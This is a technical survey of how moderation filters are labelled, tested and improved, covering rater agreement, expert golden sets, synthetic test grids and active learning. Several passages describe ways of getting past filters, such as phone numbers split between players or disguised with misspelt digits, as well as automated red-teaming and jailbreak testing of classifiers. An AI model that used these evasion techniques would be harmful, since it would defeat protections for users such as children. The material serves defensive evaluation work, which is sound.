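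Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one outcome dominates, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls a paradox. In every row of this table, two reviewers each catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of permitted items, and they make their mistakes independently.

| Violations in the set | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 0.42 |
| 0.01% | 98.0% | 0.01 |

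As violations become rarer, raw agreement rises while kappa falls almost to zero. The low kappa partly reflects a real problem, since nearly everything these reviewers flag at a prevalence of 0.01% is a false alarm, but it does not mean that they have become worse at their jobs. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* lists this sensitivity to prevalence among the standard criticisms of kappa, along with its unrealistic assumption about how people guess.

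Other measures don't necessarily help. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives an example in which the observers agreed only on the common outcome, yet one alternative, the AC1 index, was very close to raw agreement. A safety team using AC1 could therefore still get a high score when its labelers never agree on the rare harmful cases. A simpler approach is to calculate kappa on a set with a roughly even mix of labels, such as Pinterest's golden set for adult content, and compare it only with results from similar mixes.

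Roblox sends the same examples to several people and measures their raw agreement. If their labels agree at least 80% of the time, it concludes that moderators can apply the policy consistently. Below 80%, the policy or the training may be confusing. Roblox separately tests whether people give the correct answers on the golden set, and experts also review a sample of ordinary decisions.

The mix of violations and permitted items affects how demanding the 80% threshold is. With an even mix, two reviewers who reach it have a kappa of about 0.6. If each reviewer flags only one item in ten, they would agree on 82% by chance, so 80% agreement is less than chance. Roblox doesn't say what mix it uses.

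### Auditing labels for rare categories

In 2022, Markov and colleagues audited ten marked items and ten high-scoring items per category. The marked items exposed labels that were too strict, and the high-scoring items helped to show what labellers had overlooked. They treated the auditor's decisions as correct and calculated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

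For instance, an auditor might confirm nine of the ten items that labellers marked as violations. Among ten high-scoring items, the auditor might find eight violations, where the labellers had marked six of the eight and neither of the other two items. The labellers would then have 15 correct flags, one false alarm and two misses, for an F1 score of about 0.91. A random audit of ten or 20 items would usually contain no violations.

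The method can't find a violation that the labellers missed and the filter also scored as harmless, so it may overstate recall. Ten items is also a very small sample. Even if all ten labels are right, the true error rate in that group could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

Markov and colleagues added a check that covered the whole training set. They split the set in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the half it hadn't seen. They flagged items where the model disagreed with the existing label. Auditors then checked a random sample of the flagged items, and if more than 30% had wrong labels, labellers relabelled all the flagged items. The team also met regularly with labellers to discuss disputed cases and add examples to the instructions.

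### One reviewer, three reviewers or a language model

Tian and colleagues used their golden set for adult content to compare labellers. They report every result as a percentage-point difference from the result of one non-expert reviewer.

| Labeller | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of three reviewers | +2.5 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, prompt for few false alarms | −1.0 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
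| GPT-5, balanced prompt | −8.2 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | −19.8 | +22.5 | +47.7 |

Three reviewers voting together did better than one reviewer on all three measures. The language models mostly reduced one kind of error while making more of another, and changing the wording of the prompt changed GPT-5's recall by almost 24 points. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models are about as good as one non-expert but not yet as good as the experts.

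Dobi and colleagues later tested newer models in two policy areas. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 had a false-alarm rate 2.7 points below the single reviewer's but missed more violations, with recall 14 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 4 points more recall and 3.3 points more false alarms. A majority vote of three language models came closer to the single reviewer, with F1 scores 1.8 points lower in one area and 0.6 points lower in the other. A majority vote of three people scored 3.4 and 2.7 points above the single reviewer. All these models now have successors, so these rankings will become outdated sooner than the reasons for testing each new labeller on the same golden set.

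The results are relative, so they don't directly show how often anyone was right, but they do set some limits. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had recall 22.6 percentage points above the single reviewer's. Since recall can't exceed 100%, that reviewer caught at most about 77% of the violations in the adult-content set. Reviewers may miss a smaller share in everyday work, because the golden set has more difficult cases.

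Adding a second and third reviewer also helped less than it would have if reviewers erred independently. If one reviewer catches 75% of violations, a majority vote of three independent reviewers should catch about 84%, a gain of nine points. The actual gain was four points. Unless the single reviewer caught fewer than about 60%, reviewers were probably missing many of the same violations, and a majority vote can't recover a violation that most of them miss.

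### More items or more raters

A team with a fixed labelling budget has to choose between more items and more raters per item. With *N* items and *K* raters for each, it pays for *N* × *K* labels. Suppose items differ from one another with variance *σ*ᵢ², and different raters' labels for the same item vary with variance *σ*ᵣ². If each item has its own raters, the variance of an estimated average is

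*σ*ᵢ²/*N* + *σ*ᵣ²/(*NK*).

The budget fixes the second term, however the team divides the money between more items and more raters per item. The first term shrinks only with more items. So a team estimating an average does best with one rater per item and as many items as possible, provided the raters don't make systematic errors.

This changes if the team wants to know how opinion divides. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report that the usual one to five raters are often too few for this and that more than ten are often necessary. Their advice rests on simulations by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025). *Forest vs Tree* fitted statistical models to real sets of human ratings and simulated two AI models, one whose answers varied just as people's did and one with added noise. It then looked for the smallest number of ratings that reliably showed which model was better.

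Telling two simulated models apart by majority vote took 2,500 toxicity ratings of social media comments, and worked best with one rater per comment. Comparing the full spread of answers took only 1,000 ratings, but worked best with 120 raters per comment, which covers only about eight comments. Eight may be enough for that comparison, but they are far too few for a golden set, because a filter can handle all eight correctly and still fail on a rule that none of them tests.

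These simulations treated the ratings of each item as independent, but one strict rater may affect hundreds of items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters by resampling real raters together with the batches of comments they had rated. On the toxicity data, the number of ratings needed for a majority-vote comparison rose from 500 to 2,500. For a set of chatbot conversations, the same comparison needed 5,000 ratings with 40 raters per conversation, up from 1,000 ratings with one rater in the earlier simulation. The best number of raters therefore depends on the simulation as well as on the measure.

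A golden set should contain the right decision for each item under a written policy, and getting that decision right usually depends more on having good experts than on having many labelers. A sensible plan is to have two experts label each item independently and to collect more labels only where they disagree. Recording who gave each label lets the team check later whether one person was unusually strict.

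### When experts disagree

Annotators can settle some disagreements by discussing them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 of the randomly chosen posts and settled 21 by discussion, clarifying the guidelines as they went. A third annotator decided the other ten. Across all the posts, most disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance or threats.

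Other disagreements reflect real differences in judgement. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) found that similar numbers of raters chose "safe" and "unsafe" for about a quarter of the chatbot conversations it studied. A small panel can miss such a split, because three randomly chosen raters will all agree one time in four even when opinion is evenly divided.

The choice of experts can change the labels too. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. A company should decide openly whose reading its policy follows, not leave that to whoever labels the item.

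A test can discard the disputes that remain. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), which tests moderation decisions on images with text, sends experts any case on which language models disagree and removes the case if it is still ambiguous. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out ambiguous cases, which a real filter must still decide. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) instead keeps disputed items in a separate group. It scores models in the usual way on items where people agree, and on disputed items it compares the models' probabilities with the spread of human answers.

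For a safety filter, keeping the groups separate also shows how much a result depends on unsettled rules. Suppose a filter misses five of 1,000 agreed violations and passes 12 of 20 disputed items. Its miss rate is 0.5% on the agreed cases, but 1.7% if all the disputed items count as violations. Labelling more ordinary cases won't resolve that difference. The policy writers have to decide what the rule means, and the team can then rescore the 20 items without rerunning the filter.

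## Generating large synthetic test sets from a few human findings

Once experts have decided how the filter should have handled a failure, a team can have a language model write thousands of variants of it to find out how far the weakness extends. The variants are useful only if their labels are right and they differ in ways that affect the filter's decisions. Much of the evidence on how to produce such variants comes from experiments in which developers trained filters on synthetic cases, because a bad batch soon produces a worse filter.

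### From one seed to a grid of cases

The team first finds out which features of the seed made the filter fail by changing one feature at a time and running the filter again. Suppose the seed is the exchange in which two players share a phone number by taking turns to type misspelt digits. If the filter blocks the number when one player types all the misspelt digits, but passes it when two players alternate with ordinary numerals, the split between speakers matters more than the spelling.

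Markov and colleagues automated a similar search to learn what made their filter flag a text. A program deleted pieces of each text until the filter's score fell below 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16, leaving the few words or symbols responsible for the score. About 3% of these fragments pointed to a problem, such as a full stop that raised the score.

The team then lists other values for each feature of the seed.

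| Feature | Value in the seed | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Two players taking turns | One player; three players |
| Digits | Misspelt words | Numerals; letters that look like digits; a mixture |
| Spacing | Consecutive messages | Five or 20 unrelated messages between digits |
| Lead-in | None | A direct request; a hint |
| Topic | Trading items | Arranging a match; school |
| Language | English | Spanish; Portuguese; Arabic; Korean |

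These values give 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 1,620 combinations, or cells. One cell might be a Spanish chat in which three players arrange a match and type a phone number in numerals, with five unrelated messages between digits. Five chats per cell would make 8,100 cases. But variants of one seed tend to fail together, so testing the full grid often wastes money. A few dozen well-chosen cells can include every pair of values at least once, and the team can spend the rest of the budget on new seeds.

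Each violating chat also needs a permitted version that changes only the fact that decides the label and keeps as much of the rest as possible.

| Violation | Permitted near-twin |
|---|---|
| Two players alternate the digits of a phone number | Two players alternate the scores of their last ten rounds |
| A player spreads a phone number over a long chat about trading | A player quotes ten prices over a long chat about trading |
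| A player asks for someone's number and gets it | A player asks for the door code in a puzzle and gets it |

Without the harmless twins, a filter could pass the test by blocking every chat with ten digits in it. Roblox has published a synthetic test set of this kind for personal-information filters. According to ROOST, an organisation that shares open safety tools, the set's chats among several users are built around known evasion techniques. Open Source For You's *Roblox Open-Sources AI Safety Models* reports that the set also has harmless conversations that look like attempts to share personal information.

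The model will write some chats more than once. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies need more care because a tool that compares meanings may treat "number" and "numb3r" as the same, even though the changed character may be what gets past the filter. Comparing cases only within a cell is safer, because they should all use the same trick.

Labels should be based on the finished chat, because models don't always write what the prompt requested. A chat that should contain a full phone number may have only six digits, and a made-up list of scores may look like a phone number. Judge models, which are language models that label items in place of people, can label the chats first. People then label the cases on which the judges disagree and check a random sample of those on which they agree. If people check 300 of these and find no wrong labels, the rule of three gives 95% confidence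 that less than 1% of the labels the judges agreed on are wrong.

Finally, the team stores each case with its seed, cell, label and policy version, and with the model and prompt that produced it. The seed is especially important because all variants of a seed should go either into training or into the held-out set. Otherwise, the filter trains on near-copies of its test cases.

### Four ways to write the cases

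| Method | What people supply | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Sentences with blanks to fill | Exact control over what changes | Repetitive wording |
| Few-shot prompting | A handful of real failures | Wording close to real cases | Cases stay near the examples |
| Structured generation | A policy and a list of attributes | Coverage that the team can count | Nothing outside the list |
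| Generation from a constitution | Written lists of forbidden and permitted subjects | No need for real cases | Wording may be unlike that of users |

Templates work well when the team can describe a weakness exactly. An early version of OpenAI's filter confidently classed the phrase "black women" as hateful. To correct this, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the blank either with a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. The filter could then learn that neither the name of a group nor a negative word is hateful by itself, although a filter trained this way may learn to recognize the template instead.

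The same team had too few examples of self-harm to train a first filter, so it also used templates to write prompts for GPT-3. Each prompt specified a randomly chosen narrator, time of the event, type of text and word that had to appear, such as "camera". It also banned the phrase "self-harm", which forced the model to describe the act in other words.

Few-shot prompting gives the model real failures to imitate. Markov and colleagues used it for subcategories that still had few examples after several rounds of collecting real ones. People labelled the new texts, and adding them improved the filter. Similarly, Roblox (2025) asked moderators to invent ways of sharing personal information and had language models rewrite them. One model turned "my phone number is 346" into "my numb3r is actually threefour6". Roblox then added the cases its filter missed to the training data.

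Structured generation starts from a list of attributes. An early example is *AART* (AI-Assisted Red-Teaming), which Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) developed at Google. For an imaginary writing app, a language model listed dangerous activities, formats such as adverts or encyclopedia articles, and regions of the world. AART combined entries from the three lists and asked a model to write a harmful request for each combination. It also asked the model to explain how the request fitted each attribute, and stored the attributes with the request.

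The lists did not guarantee an even mix. Five regions accounted for 53.4% of region mentions, "how-to" guides made up 5% of requests, and 13 formats appeared only once each. Each request came with its attributes, so a team could find these gaps without labelling everything again. In a manual check of 120 requests, Radharapu and colleagues judged 92.5% to be good enough for testing. Nearly all concerned the intended activity, but only 85% used one of the formats plausibly.

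Google's later *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the list of subjects more detailed. It trains a model on 2,576 expert-written examples to divide a broad subject into three levels of topics. A second model searches for published sources on each topic and extracts details such as the country and the group of people affected, and a third step turns these into test questions. The stored topics also help testers find which topics cause failures. In tests of medical advice, questions about malpractice liability and emergency procedures caused most of the unsafe answers.

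Roblox used structured generation because real chat is also unbalanced. Most requests for personal information on its platform are for accounts on popular social networks, so a filter trained only on real chat could do badly on email addresses or phone numbers. Roblox's prompts combined a context, a type of information, a kind of user, a language and sample lines of chat. For the second version of its filter, Roblox expanded its synthetic data and training from 17 languages to 189.

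*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a constitution, a set of written rules, to build filters for information about chemical weapons. The constitution listed forbidden subjects, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to comply with any request, wrote questions on each subject and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals. The team then made more cases by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, and by adding known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

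When the rules change, the team can edit the lists and generate the data again. Roblox Guard 1.0, a filter for conversations with AI models, uses a similar approach with a company's full policy. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave a model the policy and asked it to plan and write attacks on each rule. Three other models answered the attacks, and judge models labelled the answers.

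### What helped and what hurt

Synthetic cases help most when a team has no other examples of what its policy forbids. Roblox Guard 1.0 was trained on 384,233 examples, about 45% of them synthetic and the rest from public safety datasets. When Nandwana and colleagues left out the synthetic examples, the filter's F1 score on a test of Roblox's own policy fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. People wrote the attacks in that test and policy experts labelled the answers, so recognising the generator's style cannot fully explain the gain from synthetic data. The score fell only from 91.9% to 89.4% on Aegis 1.0, a public test whose rules the public training data already covered.

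Markov and colleagues measured the benefit of adding data in stages as they built a filter. They began with about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 curated synthetic ones, and finally 60,000 labelled examples from real use. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve. A score is high when the filter can catch most violations with few false alarms, and a perfect filter scores 1.

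| Category | Public data | With synthetic cases added | With real cases added as well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic cases helped most with hate, the subject of the contrasting templates. They barely helped with self-harm, and the score for graphic violence fell. The real examples brought larger gains in all four categories, even though they were added last, when improvement is usually harder. The real examples came from the same kind of traffic as the test.

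Adding more synthetic data can make a filter worse. In another experiment, Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as they already had and labelled each one by what its prompt had asked for, without checking the text. The filter got worse, probably because wrong labels diluted a large, accurate dataset. Earlier studies had found that such data helped, but many of them began with only a handful of labelled examples.

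Wrong labels are likely because the generator's idea of harmful text may differ from the policy's. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that a simple request for "unsafe" examples reflects the generator's own safety training. The results are often harmless, and training on them makes the protected model refuse too much. Sharma and colleagues recommend removing refusals and off-topic text, and checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They note that they did not test all of their advice in controlled experiments.

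Another approach is to make models argue about each label. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) choose a label and ask a model to write a difficult case that fits it. An "advocate" model defends the label, and a panel of judge models decides whether to accept it. If the judges can't agree, the generator revises the case to meet their objections, and the program discards the case after too many failed attempts. For a rule about users who repeat the same message, the generator wrote a case in which a customer asked whether adding to a bet would raise the payout and then whether it would lower it. One judge model classed the second question as a rewording of the first, so the generator replaced one of them with a question about cashing out early. This revision made the label clearer but removed a case on which a real filter might fail.

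Permitted cases near the boundary were as important as violations. Sharma and colleagues trained one version of their filter without cases from the list of permitted subjects, but kept a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the permitted cases made the filter more than 40% more robust to attacks, probably because a filter trained without them gives high scores to ordinary chemistry questions, so the operator has to set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and more attacks score below it. Lists of unrelated subjects also helped, both harmless ones and harmful ones outside the filter's scope.

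Harmless test cases that closely resemble harmful ones must actually be permitted content. Sharma and colleagues left one batch of "benign" examples from automated red-teaming out of a later filter's training data because they were too close to the forbidden subjects and confused the training. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, prompts its generators for a risky case and a similar harmless one together and verifies the results at the end.

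### Measuring variety

Language models tend to repeat themselves, and this can be hard to notice in a large test set. The simplest check is to count how many cases fall into each cell of the grid, as Radharapu and colleagues did with keywords. About 38% of AART's requests mentioned a dangerous activity from its list and 41% mentioned a region. In the four human-written or web-based datasets they compared it with, the highest figures were about 10% and 3%. The comparison was bound to favour AART, because the keywords came from the lists used to write its requests. Counting cells can reveal gaps only in the features that someone thought to include in the grid.

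Other measures detect repeated wording inside the cells. One is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct. The messages "add me my number is five" and "add me my number is six" contain three such sequences each. Two sequences appear in both messages, so four of the six are distinct and the score is 0.67. Another measure is the compression ratio, which is the size of a file divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means little variety. Both measures depend on length, so a team should cut the texts to similar lengths before comparing two sets.

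Variety in wording affects how well a filter learns. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered a model into producing bad answers by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activations. Stronger steering generally made the answers fit the intended fault better but also made them more alike. In one example, where the answers contradicted a source text, training worked best with moderate steering. The best steered data produced better detectors than data from ordinary prompts for three of the four faults tested, but only 41 of 136 steering settings beat prompting.

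They therefore scored each set on how well it showed the fault, how coherent the text was and how much it varied, then took the harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. This combined score predicted the quality of the trained detector more consistently than the fault and coherence scores alone. A team can use such a score to reject a poor batch before paying people to label it.

None of these measures detects a blind spot that the generator and the filter share. If neither was trained on text containing a new slang word, the generator won't write it, and the filter will pass the test but miss the word in real chat. This is most likely when the filter was trained on the same generator's output. Using several generators reduces the risk, and *SingGuard-NSFA* uses 74 open models. But models trained on similar text may all lack the same word.

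A team can also keep some attack methods out of the training data and use them as tests. Sharma and colleagues tested their filters on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the training data. The filter for the model's answers did better on these than on familiar attacks. They suspect that some unusual attacks garbled the answers, making them look more suspicious. An unfamiliar attack can therefore be an easy test, and cases that people find after the filter is finished remain the better check for shared blind spots.

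### Measuring realism

One direct way to test realism is to train a simple classifier to tell synthetic violations from real ones. If it is right only about half the time on new, evenly mixed cases, it has found no difference, but if it is right 95% of the time, the synthetic cases have a recognisable style that a filter could also learn. The comparison should use confirmed real violations, because even realistic synthetic violations ought to look different from ordinary chat. It should also check surface features such as length, which Deshpande and colleagues tracked because a detector might rely on it.

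People can check realism too, by reading synthetic and real cases in random order and guessing which is which. For translated or paraphrased cases, they also need to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues automated the check on meaning for their tests by giving a model the original question and the altered version, then removing the altered version if the two answers had too little in common.

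Another check is whether a filter does equally well on synthetic and human-made tests of the same rule. Mazza and Levi ran ten models on both kinds of test for four rules, and people verified the synthetic labels. These are the results for GPT-5-mini, which was not trained on their data, and for a smaller model that they trained on synthetic cases.

| Rule | GPT-5-mini, human test | GPT-5-mini, synthetic test | Trained model, human test | Trained model, synthetic test |
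|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeated messages | 94% | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| Employee privacy | 87% | 98% | 87% | 98% |
| Following a plan's instructions | 92% | 93% | 93% | 98% |
| Health regulations | 73% | 94% | 89% | 99% |

All ten models were more accurate on the synthetic tests for privacy and health. On the health rule, GPT-5-mini made mistakes on 27% of the human cases but only 6% of the synthetic ones. GPT-5-mini had no familiarity with the training data that could explain this gap, so the synthetic cases were probably easier. One possible cause is that judge models had to agree on each label, which removes cases that are hard for models to classify. On the tests about plans, however, GPT-4.1 did worse on the synthetic cases, scoring 58% compared with 80% on the human ones.

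Realism and variety can conflict, because a trick that nobody has used yet is unlike real traffic. *Fence* (2026) describes a generator built mainly to produce realistic cases, with automated red-teaming used to search for unusual attacks. A team that needs both is better off with two separate test sets, because the overall score on a mixed set is hard to interpret.

### Why the failure rate on a synthetic set is not the failure rate in use

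A failure rate depends on the test cases as much as on the system being tested. Rashid and colleagues asked the same AI models four sets of questions. They counted a reply as a failure if it gave medical advice without any warning or responded unsafely to a question about self-harm. These are the failure rates for one of the models, which they call Model C.

| Source of the questions | Medical advice | Self-harm |
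|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary synthetic generation | 6.90% | 2.25% |
| People | 17.51% | 1.93% |
| NodeSyn with two levels of topics | 26.72% | 7.45% |
| NodeSyn with three levels of topics | 31.25% | 9.89% |

The same model's medical failure rate varied from about 7% to 31% across the test sets. None of these figures measures how often it fails real users, because none of the sets matches the mix of questions that users ask. NodeSyn is meant to find failures, so its higher failure rates count as a success.

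A filter that passes more cases may not be making more mistakes. One safety filter classed 13.69% of the human-written self-harm questions as safe, but 56.35% of those NodeSyn generated. Rashid and colleagues see this as a weakness in the filter. However, their human reviewers checked whether the questions were about the right subject. Some may have been questions that researchers or health workers could legitimately ask, which a filter should pass.

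False-alarm rates vary in the same way. Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of real conversations. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test.

A test set can also become too easy as a filter improves on it. The first version of Roblox's filter for personal information scored 94% F1 on the company's English test set in 2025. The same version scored 63% on a refreshed internal set, although the filter was given only one user's side of each conversation in that comparison. The second version scored 91% on the refreshed set, 89% on the published synthetic chats and 99.8% on a public dataset.

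The effect of the mix is easy to calculate. The overall miss rate is the miss rate for each type of violation, weighted by how common that type is:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of violations of each type × miss rate for that type).

Suppose a filter misses 1% of phone numbers typed in one message and 30% of those that players split across several messages. A synthetic set with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 15.5%. If only 2% of real attempts are split, the miss rate in real use is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.6%.

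A team that knows the real share of each type from samples of live traffic can reweight its synthetic results this way, provided that the synthetic cases of each type are as hard as the real ones. Reweighting cannot account for a type of violation that is missing from the grid.

The wrong mix of cases can also make a worse filter look better. Suppose a new version misses only 10% of numbers split across messages but 2% of those in one message. The miss rate on the synthetic set falls from 15.5% to 6%, but the miss rate in use rises from about 1.6% to 2.2%.

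## Choosing which cases people should review next

Live traffic and large synthetic sets both contain far more cases than people can label. Active learning is a method for choosing the next cases to label so that each label improves the filter as much as possible. It works as a loop:

1. Train the filter on the cases that people have already labelled.
2. Run it on a large pool of unlabelled cases and record the scores.
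3. Use a selection rule to pick a batch from the pool.
4. Have people label the batch according to the policy.
5. Add the new labels to the training data and start again, until the labelling budget runs out or the filter stops improving.

The loop needs some violations to start from, and a random sample contains very few. Silcock and Löwe (2026) point out in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* that teams therefore tend to find the first ones by keyword search, which favours some kinds of case in ways that are hard to predict. Someone looking for news about contraception might search for "birth control", because "the pill" is too ambiguous, and get mostly Catholic perspectives. Seed cases from red-teamers are similarly biased towards the tricks that red-teamers think of.

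### Five selection rules

Suppose a chat filter blocks anything that scores above 0.60. These six invented chats are in its pool, and a second model has scored them too.

| Chat | Correct decision | Filter's score | Second model's score | Like the labelled cases? | Rule most likely to select it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Phone number in numerals | Block | 0.98 | 0.97 | Yes | High score |
| List of ten game scores | Pass | 0.71 | 0.68 | Yes | High score |
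| Phone number with letters for some digits | Block | 0.52 | 0.55 | Yes | Uncertainty |
| Phone number split between two players | Block | 0.05 | 0.80 | Yes | Disagreement |
| Invitation to a new app under a slang name | Block | 0.02 | 0.03 | No | Distance |
| Home address disguised as talk about trading | Block | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes | Random, with luck |

Random selection gives every case the same chance of being reviewed. It can find any kind of failure, but only as often as that failure occurs, so reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless messages.

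High-score selection picks cases that the filter rates as likely violations. The filter already blocks most of them, so the failures in the batch are mainly false alarms, such as the list of game scores. The batch will also include some misses if the team sets the review cut-off below the blocking threshold. High-score selection also supplies confirmed violations, which a new filter needs for training.

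Uncertainty sampling picks the cases with scores closest to 0.5. It finds borderline misses and false alarms, and a few more training examples can correct many of these. A team that blocks at 0.60 may prefer to review cases near that score, where a small change in score can change the decision.

Selection by disagreement compares several models, or several runs of one model. A method called BALD runs the same model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the results differ. If *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a score of 0.5,

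BALD score = *H*(average score) − average of *H*(each score).

A message that scores 0.5 in every run gets a BALD score of 0. One that scores 0.1 in half the runs and 0.9 in the rest has the same average but a BALD score of 0.53 bits. The first message may be ambiguous, whereas a label for the second would show which runs scored it correctly. Comparing separately built models can also reveal a violation that the filter scored as harmless, if another model gave it a higher score.

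Distance-based selection picks cases unlike those already labelled. One version, Core-Set, repeatedly adds the case farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already labelled or in the batch. Another, discriminative active learning, trains a small model to tell labelled cases from unlabelled ones and selects the cases the model scores as most likely to be unlabelled. Pinterest uses a similar principle to find new golden-set items. These methods can find new kinds of violation, but most unfamiliar messages are harmless.

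All of these rules except random selection and Core-Set can fill a batch with near-copies, because similar messages get similar scores. To avoid this, Silcock and Löwe chose each batch in 20 parts in their version of discriminative active learning, and retrained the small model after each part. OpenAI weighted groups of candidates by the square root of their size, so a group of 10,000 got 10 times the weight of a group of 100 instead of 100 times.

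### OpenAI's selection experiment

In 2022, Markov and colleagues measured how much selection helped on OpenAI's real traffic. They selected some cases at random, some with high scores in each category, and some with scores closest to 0.5.

They trained a filter on 6,000 labelled public examples, ran it on 500,000 items of production traffic and selected about 2,000 for labelling. Then they retrained the filter with the new labels and repeated the process, for three rounds in total. For comparison, they ran the same steps with random selection only. The table gives the share of labelled items in each category.

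| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
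| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |

About 40% of the actively selected items broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. On a separate set of about 5,500 production items, the filter also improved more in every category with active selection than with random selection. Markov and colleagues report gains of up to tenfold for rare categories.

The ratios for the rarest categories are rough. At a rate of 0.03%, three random batches of 2,000 would contain only about two threatening messages, so one more or fewer would greatly change the ratio of 22. The experiment also tested the three rules together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The team had not tried selecting for diversity, because of limited computing power.

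To find out whether a rule for choosing cases reveals failures, a team needs to count the violations that the current filter would have passed. A batch with 20 times as many violations may not contain 20 times as many misses. If most of its violations score 0.95, the filter already catches them.

### Google's expert labels for unsafe adverts

Google tried a more elaborate way of finding borderline cases, which looks for similar ads with different labels (Krause and Chang, 2025, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*). A language model first labels a large pool of ads from a written description of, say, clickbait. A program then sorts the ads labelled clickbait into groups of similar ads, and does the same for those labelled harmless. Where two groups with different labels overlap, it picks the most similar pairs, with one ad from each group, and sends them to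 experts. If the experts can't review every pair, those that represent more of the pool go first.

The team uses some of the expert labels to retrain the model and the rest to test it. It repeats the process until the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with one another, or until the model stops improving.

The controlled experiment used two small Gemini models and two tasks, one harder than the other. For each task, Krause and Chang trained one version of each model on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers and another on expert labels, about 250 for the harder task and 400 to 450 for the easier one. The table gives agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa.

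| Model and task | Crowd labels | Expert labels | Experts with one another |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The smaller model did about as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000, and the larger one did much better with the few hundred. Neither model agreed with the experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another.

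The "10,000x" in the title comes from a separate claim about larger models in Google's production systems. Krause and Chang write that these models needed up to 10,000 times less data, with equal or better quality, but they give no results for them. In the experiment, the number of training labels fell by a factor of about 220 to 400.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing better ads. The expert labels were more accurate, since crowd workers agreed with the experts at a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The share of violations also rose from about 5% to about 40%. A third set of randomly chosen ads, labelled by experts, would have helped to separate these effects. Krause and Chang say that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa is above 0.8.

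The method works only if the first model correctly labels at least some of the violations in an area. If the model labels every ad for a new kind of scam as harmless, no pair in that area has different labels, and the experts never see the scam.

### Looking near known failures

Some selection rules use surrounding events as well as a case's own score. When Roblox released its filter for personal information in November 2025, it reported that two ways of selecting chats for labelling had worked best. One was ordinary uncertainty sampling. The other looked for users whom the filter had blocked in some conversations but not in the ones that followed. A user who fails to share a phone number may keep trying until something works, so the later chats were more likely to contain wording that got past the filter.

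This second sampler can find a violation with a score near zero, because it selects the user's next chat regardless of its score. It needs a record of which messages came from the same person, and it can't find someone who gets past the filter on the first attempt.

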